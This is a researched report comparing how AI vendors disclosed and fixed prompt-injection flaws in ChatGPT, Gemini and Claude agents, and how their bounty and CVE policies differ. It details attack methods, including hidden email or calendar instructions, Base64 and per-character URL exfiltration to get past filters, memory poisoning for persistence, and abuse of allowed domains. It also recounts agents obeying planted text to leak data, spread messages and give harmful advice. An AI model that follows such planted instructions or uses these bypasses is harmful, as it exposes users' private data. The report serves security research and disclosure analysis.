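The attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* starts with an email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items", which looks like a routine message about staffing. It contains instructions that can be hidden from the recipient in tiny or white text. They tell ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, then open the attacker's "public employee lookup" page with those details in its web address. When the user later asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail, it reads this email with the rest and follows the instructions.

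The researchers failed several times before this worked. Deep Research refused an email that told it to send personal details to an outside address, and another that claimed the user had asked for this. Even when the model accepted the task, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers questioned the agent about its tools and learned that one of them, browser.open, fetches a page directly. ChatGPT also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt went wrong.

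They then named the tool in the email. Some requests still failed, so they added that the connection was sometimes unreliable and that the agent should keep trying. The agent now reached the attacker's page more often, but sometimes left out the personal details. In the final version, they told it to convert the details to Base64 first, supposedly to secure them. Base64 rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters that anyone can convert back, so it protects nothing. Radware could not see the software that handled outgoing requests, but infers that the trick worked because the model did the conversion itself, so that software received only a harmless-looking string.

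### What the 100% success rate covered

Radware reports that the final version worked every time "in repeated tests", but does not say how many tests it ran. In its scenario, the inbox already contained an HR email with an employee's name and address. The user asked Deep Research to check every source about "my new employee process", a request that closely matched the attacker's email.

The 100% figure therefore measures how reliably the agent obeyed once it had read the email, in an inbox that held what the attacker wanted. It does not measure how often an attacker would succeed against a stranger, who might never connect Gmail or might ask about something else. The user's question matters less here than it did with Copilot, though, because a request to summarize the day's mail makes the agent read all of it.

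Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter notice with the same name, gives a lower figure for a cruder attack. A simple instruction and a plain web address worked roughly half the time. The rate rose considerably when the researchers made the request urgent and the address look like a compliance check. This is hard to reconcile with the article, in which the simplest attempts failed outright. The "simple" email in the notice may already have named the tool or used Base64, but Radware does not explain the discrepancy.

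### Why the victim's company sees so little

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser requested an image, so at least one request began on the company's equipment. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers contacted the attacker directly. The stolen text never passed through the ChatGPT app on the employee's computer, so the company's web filters and monitoring software had nothing to inspect, and blocking the attacker's site on the company network would not have helped.

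The attacker also did not need a trusted site to relay the data, whereas Aim had needed Teams. ChatGPT would show images only from certain addresses, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open. The agent resisted opening suspicious addresses in the failed attempts, but a sufficiently insistent email overcame that.

An attentive user might have noticed an odd line in the agent's report, because the sample email that Radware printed contains an instruction for the agent to include a "Compliance Status" from the attacker's page. Radware's chief technology officer, David Aviv, therefore slightly overstated the case when he said the victim had "no visible cue", according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. The malicious email also stayed in the inbox, where a security team that knew the pattern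 could find it. But the team could not have determined from its own records whether the agent had obeyed or what it had sent.

Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, but this is weak evidence because Radware also considers such thefts nearly impossible to detect from the customer's side. Only OpenAI could check whether anyone had exploited it, and the company has not said publicly whether it searched its logs.

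### AgentFlayer

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the AgentFlayer attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker hides instructions in one-pixel-high white text in a document, which the victim uploads to ChatGPT for a summary. The attacker writes that the summary request was a mistake and that the user is a developer on a deadline who urgently needs API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to online services. ChatGPT then searches the victim's connected Google Drive for keys and puts them in the address of an image in its answer.

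OpenAI had anticipated this route. Before ChatGPT displayed an image, it sent the address to a check called url_safe, which rejected Zenity's first server.

But url_safe accepted images from Azure Blob, Microsoft's cloud storage service, where outsiders can rent space and log every request for their files, including any text attached to a file's address. Zenity stored a picture there and read the stolen keys in the log. Copilot's list of permitted image sources had a similar gap.

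Zenity calls this a "0click" attack, although the victim in its article has to upload the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a stronger version, in which the file only has to appear in the victim's Drive, for instance because someone shared it. An ordinary request to summarise a meeting could then trigger the attack. That would be as close to zero-click as EchoLeak, but Zenity's article does not demonstrate it. The Decoder adds that the attack could move only small amounts of data, not whole documents. This limit would not have protected API keys, which are short.

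### ZombieAgent

OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by making ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as given, so it could no longer attach stolen text to the end. On 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the restriction.

Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, wrote Radware's *ZombieAgent*. His malicious email supplied a separate web address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the addresses in order, and the attacker's server recorded which ones it opened. ChatGPT leaked the name "Zvika Doe" in nine requests without changing any of the addresses.

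To keep the characters in order, Babo numbered the addresses, with one for "a" in the first position, another for "a" in the second, and so on. For a block of *b* characters, the email needs 26 × *b* addresses for letters and 10 × *b* for digits. A block of ten characters takes 360 addresses, or 370 with a numbered space for each position. The method is practical for stealing something short, like a password, but clumsy for a longer text such as a contract.

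Babo also made the attack last beyond one conversation by using ChatGPT's Memory feature, which stores information about the user between chats. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using connectors and Memory in the same chat, and from opening an attacker's address stored in Memory. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still use both in the same chat if it read Memory before using a connector.

If the victim shared a poisoned file with ChatGPT, the file could plant a rule in Memory for ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any question. The web addresses were in that email and not in Memory, which is presumably how the attack avoided the second safeguard. Another planted rule was for ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Opening a new chat did not remove either rule.

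Two further demonstrations went beyond stealing one person's data. In one, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious message to each address, so the attack could spread through an organisation. In the other, the attacker altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Radware again reported a 100% success rate without giving the number of tests. This time there is some outside support, because Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's reward programme, reproduced the attack the day after Radware submitted its improved version.

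### AgentForger and another route out

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets companies create AI agents that work on their own. The victim clicked a genuine ChatGPT link whose address contained the attacker's instructions, much as in Reprompt and SearchLeak. The victim's Agent Builder then created an agent, connected it to the email, calendar and file accounts the victim had already authorised, and turned off its approval prompts. The attacker controlled the agent from then on. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker sent orders in emails with subjects beginning "TASK", and the agent emailed back the results.

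AgentForger needed a click, and its instructions came from a link rather than from content the assistant was reading, so it falls outside the strict definition of indirect prompt injection. It was also easier to fix. OpenAI blocked that route completely by removing the part of the address that carried the instructions.

Removing it would not by itself delete an agent that an attacker had already created. Zenity says such an agent could keep working long after the click, but does not say whether OpenAI looked for any. Rules planted in Memory through ZombieAgent raise the same problem. In both cases, customers had a reason to inspect their accounts after the fix, but without a notice from OpenAI, they could learn that only from whoever found the flaw.

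ChatGPT could also leak data without connectors. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a hidden path to the internet, which a single malicious prompt could use to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. Cato later found a comparable gap in Copilot's sandbox.

### What OpenAI told finders and users

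| Case | Reported | Fixed | First public account | OpenAI's known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Zenity, August 2025 | Issued a patch |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Radware, 18 September 2025 | Marked the report resolved on 3 September; made a general statement to the press |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Radware, 8 January 2026 | Fixed the flaw |
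| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Zenity, 23 July 2026 | Acknowledged the report within a day |

According to Radware's timeline, OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August without telling Radware ("No communication to us") and acknowledged the flaw only on 3 September. The Record reports that OpenAI had said by early August that the flaw was fixed, but Radware's account is more likely to be right because Radware was a party to the exchange.

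OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the company's bug bounty programme. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was improving its safeguards against "exploits like prompt injections" and welcomed researchers who test its systems. The published remarks do not cover what OpenAI changed, how long users had been exposed or whether anyone had lost data. Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak also left out the first two details, but claimed that no customers were affected.

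OpenAI took longer to fix ZombieAgent. Radware records that Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI on 30 September and contacted the company again on 28 October, after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw 81 days after the first report, within the usual 90. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms the mid-December fix and the January publication. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, and Zenity publicly praised the company's security team. One quick fix of a simple flaw is not enough to show that OpenAI has become faster in general.

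AgentFlayer is the least well documented. Zenity's technical article gives no dates and does not say that OpenAI closed the Azure route. The Decoder reports that OpenAI received early notice and quickly patched the specific attack. Zenity's press release, *Zenity Labs Exposes Widespread AgentFlayer Vulnerabilities*, says the same about OpenAI and about Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. It adds that several other vendors declined to change anything because they considered the behaviour intended.

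All four repairs look like quiet fixes. OpenAI has not publicly explained its silence in any of these cases, and its reasons can't be inferred from the silence alone.

### OpenAI's written policies

Under its CVE policy of November 2025, OpenAI generally gives no identifier to a server-side flaw. Under the same policy, it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. To protect users, it asks the finder to keep the report private until there is a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and it promises to agree a disclosure timeline with the finder after that.

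OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy why it leaves out server-side flaws. Its promises to inform the public also apply only to flaws with a CVE identifier. OpenAI says that public CVE entries will link to its own advisories, and that a page on its Trust Portal, where it publishes security and compliance documents, will list them. A flaw like ZombieAgent, which OpenAI fixed less than a month after the policy appeared, would normally get neither. The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. Microsoft went further in May 2026, when it published a Copilot flaw and credited only its own employee.

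OpenAI's portal carries compliance notices, including one for an audit report covering the year to June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the promised CVE page exists. No known later version of the policy extends it to hosted flaws. On its short general disclosure page, OpenAI encourages good-faith research and directs people who find flaws to its bug bounty, but it does not commit to a deadline for fixing flaws or to telling users about the fixes.

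OpenAI has written in more detail about flaws in other companies' products. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it announced rules for reporting them and predicted that coordinated disclosure would become "a necessary practice" as AI systems improve. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows it, in certain circumstances, to tell the public or a government agency about a flaw without the vendor's consent. The situations differ because users of another company's software may have an update to install. Still, OpenAI has reserved the right to publish other vendors' flaws but has made no comparable promise about flaws on its own servers.

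### Is prompt injection a security flaw or a safety problem?

OpenAI separates security reports from safety reports, and it has not always treated prompt injection as a security issue. Before ShadowLeak, Rehberger showed that an indirect prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. A press account quoted in Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* says OpenAI closed his report, calling the flaw a safety issue and not technically a security concern. ZombieAgent later relied on the same ability to write to Memory.

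An older copy of OpenAI's bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd directed model-related issues to a separate feedback form. Radware nevertheless submitted ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent through Bugcrowd, and OpenAI dealt with both, so by 2025 the company was accepting reports of at least some prompt injections that stole data.

The rules became clearer on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security bounty. The new programme accepts reports of serious risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". These include text from an attacker that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the scope also includes connectors and integrations that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking assistants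 to other software. OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other.

An injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Radware's final ShadowLeak email would have qualified easily, while the simple version in its notice would have been borderline. The threshold spares OpenAI from investigating attacks that nobody can reproduce, but it excludes some that criminals could use. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker emails a thousand people who use the assistant, about a hundred could lose data. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how many attempts the rate is measured over, or whether the person reporting the flaw may choose the victim's question.

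The division between safety and security could also affect what users learn. OpenAI's CVE policy covers security flaws but not safety ones, and OpenAI has not said how it would classify email theft through a connector if it were reported through the safety programme. The programme's announcement explains how researchers can take part but does not mention telling users about the flaws they find.

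## How did Google and Anthropic handle theirs?

Google fixed the two best-documented flaws in Gemini, its AI assistant, and in one case wrote an account of its fixes for the researchers to publish. Anthropic rejected two reports about its assistant, Claude, though it soon admitted that rejecting one was a mistake. None of these four flaws has a known CVE record.

### Calendar invitations that gave Gemini orders

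*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks against Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and through Google Assistant. Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen work at Israeli universities, and Or Yair works at the security company SafeBreach.

The researchers' attack requires only the victim's email address. The attacker sends a meeting invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. Depending on a setting, Google Calendar adds the meeting automatically, only if the sender is known, or only after the victim replies. The researchers assume that most people keep the default setting. Limiting invitations to known senders would not stop a colleague or a former partner.

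The attack starts only when the victim asks Gemini something like "what are my next events?", which makes it read the event titles. The researchers began each malicious title with invented markers that seemed to end the list of events, and ended it with one that seemed to start the user's own message. Gemini treated the words in between as instructions. The attack also worked through email subjects.

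Gemini has separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and so on, and as a safeguard, only a coordinating model can start them. That model receives each agent's output but not the rest of its context. The researchers therefore got the Calendar agent to include the instructions in its output, and told Gemini to wait. When the user later typed "thanks" or "sure", the coordinating model started another agent and carried out the instructions. Rehberger had already used a similar delay to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

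In the demonstrations, an invitation made Gemini open an apartment's windows, switch on the boiler, delete a meeting or start a Zoom call that showed the victim on video. Another made the phone open a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

Stealing calendar entries took two invitations containing instructions for Gemini. One made Gemini include a "source" address in its answer, with the names of the day's events attached to the address. The other made it open that address when the user wrote "thanks". The phone's browser then sent the titles of six meetings to a server that logged them. A similar email leaked the subject line of another email. These attacks exposed much less than EchoLeak could, and an attentive user might have noticed the address in Gemini's answer.

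Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim only has to do something they do several times a day. The label would also suit EchoLeak.

### What the 73% figure measures

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They adapted a risk method from the car industry, which combines the harm an attack could do with a likelihood score. The likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, for the equipment, skill, timing, knowledge and preparation the attacker needs, and for how much the user has to do. By their description, most of the attacks score:

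(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

In their written list, 10 of 14 threats are in the high-to-critical range, which is 71%. The published 73% matches 11 of 15, so they may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for the invitation version and once for the email version.

The likelihood score measures how little effort an attack takes to attempt, not how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions. The researchers tested only their own accounts and report no success rate. They also did not carry out every attack on the list. They rely on Rehberger's work for planting false information in memory, and they describe an email worm as something an attacker could build from their data-theft attack.

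They estimate that a full set of defences would cut the likelihood score to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six marks would move it into the next band. They also had to judge how hard the defences would be to beat when assigning the marks, because nobody had tested the whole set against a determined attacker.

One of the proposed defences does not depend on recognising malicious text. The assistant would work out its response twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user for permission if the two differed. For example, if a user asked to hear the week's meetings and an invitation led the assistant to open a window, it would ask first, however harmless the invitation looked.

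### Google's account of its repairs

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences and met the researchers online on 6 March. The 90 days ended on 23 May, but the paper did not appear until August, at least 160 days after the report.

On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include its response in the paper, and they printed it in full. Google said it had expanded its requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out injected instructions. It said it then reran the original prompts with many variations. Microsoft gave no comparable description of its EchoLeak fix, and OpenAI's known remarks on ShadowLeak were much vaguer.

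But Google left out some of the same details as Microsoft. It gave no date for the repairs and did not say how long users had been exposed or whether it had looked for real attacks. It also called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

That same June, Google's security blog described its layers of defence against prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues write that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their attacks. Google is not known to have issued an identifier or advisory, so this was a quiet fix, although the researchers' paper includes Google's account.

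In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that attackers could still use invitations to make Gemini leak private data, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*. The finding suggests that, as with Copilot, the repair left the model open to new wordings. It does not contradict Google, which had claimed only that its defences held against the reported attacks and variations on them.

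### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies. Researchers at Noma Security found that a planted instruction could make it act against the company using it. They discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build their own search tools.

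The attacker put instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, Gemini read the planted text along with the company's own material and followed the instructions. The researchers said the attack could have exposed emails, calendars and documents.

Like Aim, Noma called its attack zero-click, and the press again used the term loosely. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that the attack works without any user interaction, while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that a routine search by the target triggers it. The attack's success rate, if Noma measured one, is unconfirmed.

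Google fixed the flaw, and Noma published its account in December 2025, about half a year after reporting the flaw. The date of the fix is unconfirmed.

GeminiJack comes closest to being covered by Google Cloud's promise to assign CVE identifiers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act. Vertex AI Search is a Google Cloud product, and a flaw that lets an attacker steal a company's mail sounds critical. Yet no CVE record or Google Cloud bulletin for GeminiJack is known. In the same month, Google fixed a flaw in another hosted product, Integration Connectors, and that flaw did get a CVE record.

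Google may have rated GeminiJack below critical, or it may not have regarded it as a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. Noma called the flaw "an architectural weakness", and a company that agreed could conclude there was no single mistake to record. Google has not publicly given either reason.

### What Google pays for

Google's bounty rules offer some support for that second explanation. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in force when Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks separate security vulnerabilities from "abuse risks". A vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so Google would keep the feature and add protections that make large-scale exploitation harder. Prompt injections qualified for a reward as abuse risks only if the victim could not see them and they changed something in the victim's account, and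 jailbreaks did not qualify.

In October 2025 Google opened a bounty just for AI flaws, which it announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying flaws include a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and another that makes Google Home unlock a door. Both are close to attacks that Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated.

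SecurityWeek lists the top rewards. For flagship products, Google pays more for changing a victim's data than for stealing it, while for standard products the two are equal:

| Product tier | Changing a victim's account or data | Stealing sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Standard | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Other | Unconfirmed | $10,000 |

One panel now judges each report against both the abuse and the security tables and pays the higher amount, so finders no longer lose money if Google classifies an injection as abuse. The bounty still excludes problems with the content a model produces, such as jailbreaks.

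Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that, in late 2026, Google stopped accepting product reports in its separate open-source programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The change affects what the public may learn, but it does not cover the AI bounty.

Under the other change, Google will automatically publish any report that its main bounty programme receives from 1 December 2026 and that earns $10,000 or more, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and let finders remove their names and propose edits. Google says it wants to help researchers, and the AI agents they use, learn from valid reports.

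Google did not specify whether the rule covers the AI bounty. If it does, customers could read about most serious thefts of email through Gemini, because these can earn up to $15,000. They would see the finder's report rather than a notice with affected dates or a severity score. Google would also decide which flaws qualify for publication, since it sets the reward.

### Data theft through Claude's file tools

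In October 2025 Rehberger found a way to steal files from Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which a user asks Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude follows the instructions, collects private data and saves it as a file in the sandbox where it runs code. It then uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API, which developers use to store files for Claude.

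The attacker's instructions include the attacker's own API key, so the file arrives in the attacker's account, and the attacker can open it from Anthropic's website. The upload goes to Anthropic's address, which a security filter would be unlikely to block. Aim and Varonis had used Microsoft's services against Copilot in a similar way.

This route can carry far more data than an image address. SC Media quotes Rehberger as saying that an attacker could steal up to 30 megabytes at once and could upload several files. The stolen data could include past conversations that Claude saved with its memory feature. The attack works only if Claude has network access.

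Rehberger reported it on 25 October through HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's bounty reports. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. OpenAI had given much the same answer to Rehberger's report on planted memories.

Rehberger then published his findings. By 30 October Anthropic had told him that data theft of this kind was in scope after all, and that a "process hiccup" had led to the closure. Publication may have prompted the correction, or someone at Anthropic may already have been reviewing the case.

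Anthropic's documentation already warned that giving Claude network access could let a malicious file or website leak data, and it recommended precautions. The warning was useful to careful administrators, but it described only a general risk. Customers could not learn from it that someone had found a working attack, or whether Anthropic had stopped it.

The same method still worked against another product the following January. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, relays a finding by the security company PromptArmor about Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files. By default, Cowork could contact only a short list of websites, a restriction meant to prevent this kind of theft. The list included Anthropic's own API, so PromptArmor's attack uploaded the files to an attacker's account, as Rehberger's had. The finding came 81 days after Rehberger's report.

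Anthropic eventually discussed the problem in public. At the end of May 2026, Willison summarised what appears to be Anthropic's account of how it contains its agents, and noted that it includes the file-upload route among the risks the company had missed. OpenAI is not known to have been as open about ShadowLeak. But Anthropic's account came seven months after Rehberger's report, in an engineering article that an administrator checking for security notices might never see.

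### The calendar event that Anthropic declined to fix

On 9 February 2026 the browser security company LayerX publicly reported a flaw involving Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that users install to let Claude work with programs and files on their computers. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that starts with instructions in a Google Calendar event. The user then makes a vague request about the calendar, such as "take care of it". Claude reads the event, follows the instructions and uses an extension to run the attacker's program.

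Browser extensions normally run in a sandbox, but these extensions have full rights on the user's system, so an attacker could do much more than read the calendar. LayerX counts 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0. BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions vulnerability exposes users to zero click RCE* notes that the score is the researchers' own and that the flaw has no CVE identifier. Under the CVSS version Microsoft used for EchoLeak, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the attack needs no user interaction. Counting the user's request that Claude deal with the calendar as interaction would lower the score to 9.6. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* also describes the attack as needing no interaction, although the user does have to make that request.

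Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The security vendor PointGuard AI reports that Anthropic declined because the user's own configuration determines what Claude may do.

That is a reasonable position for most software. Someone who installs a program that can run commands accepts that it will run them, and the extensions would be much less useful if they could not. But the users had connected their calendars so that Claude could read their appointments, and had installed the extensions so that Claude could work on their computers. They had not agreed to let anyone who could add an event to their calendar use both together. Aim would call this an LLM scope violation.

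Google's response to the calendar attacks on Gemini may be a middle course. Google kept the connections between applications but required the user's approval for risky actions that cross from one to another. Frequent requests for approval are tiresome, and people learn to click through them. Still, having to approve once before a calendar event can trigger a command on the user's computer seems a small burden.

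### Does it matter where the software runs?

Flaws in Anthropic software that developers install do receive CVE identifiers. Rehberger reported one such flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, five months before his report on the file tools.

Claude Code asks the user before running most commands, but it ran some that it treated as safe without asking, including ping and nslookup, which look up a website's address. An attacker could hide instructions in material that Claude Code read, making it open a private file and put the contents into the website name it looked up, which sent the text to the attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 7.1 and fixed it in 11 days, on 6 June 2025.

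The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-55284. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reproduces an advisory that names the cause, the affected product and the finder. The advisory is dated 18 August, 73 days after the fix. Anthropic did not become a CNA until July 2026, so another organisation must have assigned the identifier, probably GitHub, since the entry refers to a GitHub advisory.

The lookup-command flaw closely resembles the file-upload flaw. In both cases Rehberger exploited something that Anthropic had treated as safe, and in the file-upload flaw it was Anthropic's own API. The lookup-command flaw received a CVE record, while the report of the file-upload flaw was at first rejected.

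Customers had almost nothing to do about the Claude Code flaw either, because the program updates itself and Anthropic forced old versions to update. So the identifier cannot have depended on customers having work to do. But unlike hosted Claude, Claude Code has numbered versions on users' machines, so an administrator can check whether a particular computer ever ran a vulnerable one.

Where the software runs does not explain the other cases so well:

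| Anthropic product | Where it runs | Known CVE for the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (website lookups) | User's computer | Yes |
| Git MCP server, which connects assistants to the code-tracking tool Git | User's computer | Yes, three |
| Claude's file tools | Anthropic's servers | None known |
| Claude Cowork (file upload) | Virtual machine on the user's computer | None known |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | User's computer | No |

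The flaw in Desktop Extensions, which run entirely on the user's machine, was potentially the most harmful of the five. It has no identifier, presumably because Anthropic does not accept that it is a flaw. Cowork also runs locally, but its flaw was in its list of permitted websites, which Anthropic may be able to change from its own servers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports further exceptions. All three companies paid researchers who found flaws in AI agents that work on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and then kept quiet about the flaws. Developers add these agents to their own projects and might have had old versions to replace. So the companies have sometimes stayed silent even about software that customers control.

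A flaw in Anthropic's products seems to get a record only if the software runs on the customer's side and Anthropic agrees that the fault is in its code, not in the model's behaviour or the user's settings. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the company has not published one. The pattern could also change now that Anthropic is a CNA and can itself give identifiers to flaws in hosted Claude.

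### What Anthropic pays for

Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewer could have closed Rehberger's report in good faith. Until May 2026 its disclosure programme covered technical faults such as misconfigurations and excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses", as Anthropic (2026) set out on HackerOne. If the same wording applied in October 2025, a reviewer could easily have treated a malicious document as a content issue, because the theft began with a prompt, even though it ended with a file in someone else's account.

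On 7 May 2026 Anthropic replaced that programme with a public bounty for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". The bounty excludes issues with what the model says, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably make a model break its rules whatever the request.

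Neither bounty clearly covers an indirect prompt injection that steals a user's files. The public rules do not mention prompt injection. Rehberger was assured that such thefts are in scope, but a researcher who read only the rules would have to guess. Google's published examples and OpenAI's 50% success threshold at least let a researcher judge whether a report will count.

Parts of Anthropic's rules resemble its answer to LayerX. In one mode, Claude Code edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then execute those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. It also says it may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, so some reports will end with a warning to users instead of a fix.

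Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability to keep it secret until it confirms in writing that they may publish, though it says it supports their right to publish. It does not specify whether this request still applies after it has rejected a report, which is when Rehberger published. If it does, a mistaken rejection could keep a working attack secret until Anthropic noticed the mistake.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It does not commit to disclosing flaws publicly, but when it does disclose one, it promises to credit the finder, with their permission.

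## How do the cases compare side by side?

In the table below, "up to" marks cases where the exact date of the report or the repair is not public. "None known" means no public record or notice has been found.

| Case and product | What the user did | Data at risk | Days from report to fix | CVE | Vendor's public notice | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Mail, files and chat in Copilot's context | Up to 161 | Yes | Advisory | Finder and Microsoft, same day |
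| Reprompt, consumer Copilot | Clicked a link | Personal details, chat history | 135 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | Mail, calendar, files | Unconfirmed | Yes | Advisory | Microsoft |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Clicked a link | Chats, connected accounts | Up to 260 | Yes | Advisory | Unconfirmed |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Confidential work data | 28–50 for one flaw, 83–109 for two | Yes, three | Record for one flaw, apparently none yet for two | Microsoft for one, finder for two |
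| AgentFlayer, ChatGPT | Uploaded a file | Keys stored in Google Drive | Unconfirmed | None known | None known | Finder |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Asked for research on their mail | Inbox | About 50 | None known | None known | Finder |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Made an ordinary request | Mail, saved memories | 81 | None known | None known | Finder |
| AgentForger, ChatGPT | Clicked a link | Mail, calendar, files | 4 | None known | None known | Finder |
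| Calendar invitations, Gemini | Asked about their calendar | Event titles, email subjects, location | Up to 124 | None known | Reply printed in the finders' paper | Finders |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | Ran an ordinary search | Mail, calendars, documents | Unconfirmed | None known | None known | Finder |
| File tools, Claude | Asked for a summary | Files, saved chats | Unconfirmed | None known | General warning beforehand | Finder |
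| Desktop Extensions, Claude | Asked Claude to deal with a calendar | The user's whole computer | Anthropic declined to fix it | None | None known | Finder |

The Reprompt figure comes from Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*, which reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025. Microsoft fixed it in its monthly release on 13 January 2026.

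### Which differences hold up

Microsoft assigned CVE identifiers in four of its five cases, and the fifth is unconfirmed. The other three vendors in the table have no known CVEs in their eight cases.

Neither the user's part in the attack nor the data at risk explains the difference in disclosure. SearchLeak and AgentForger both began with one click on a genuine link to the vendor's own site. Both could reach mail, calendars and files, as Varonis describes for SearchLeak in an article carried by the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft published a record for SearchLeak, but OpenAI is not known to have published anything about AgentForger. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are similarly comparable, since both began with a malicious email and an ordinary request.

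Microsoft also announced SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws before the finders did. With the other vendors, the finder always announced first. This mostly reflects the same difference in whether vendors publish at all.

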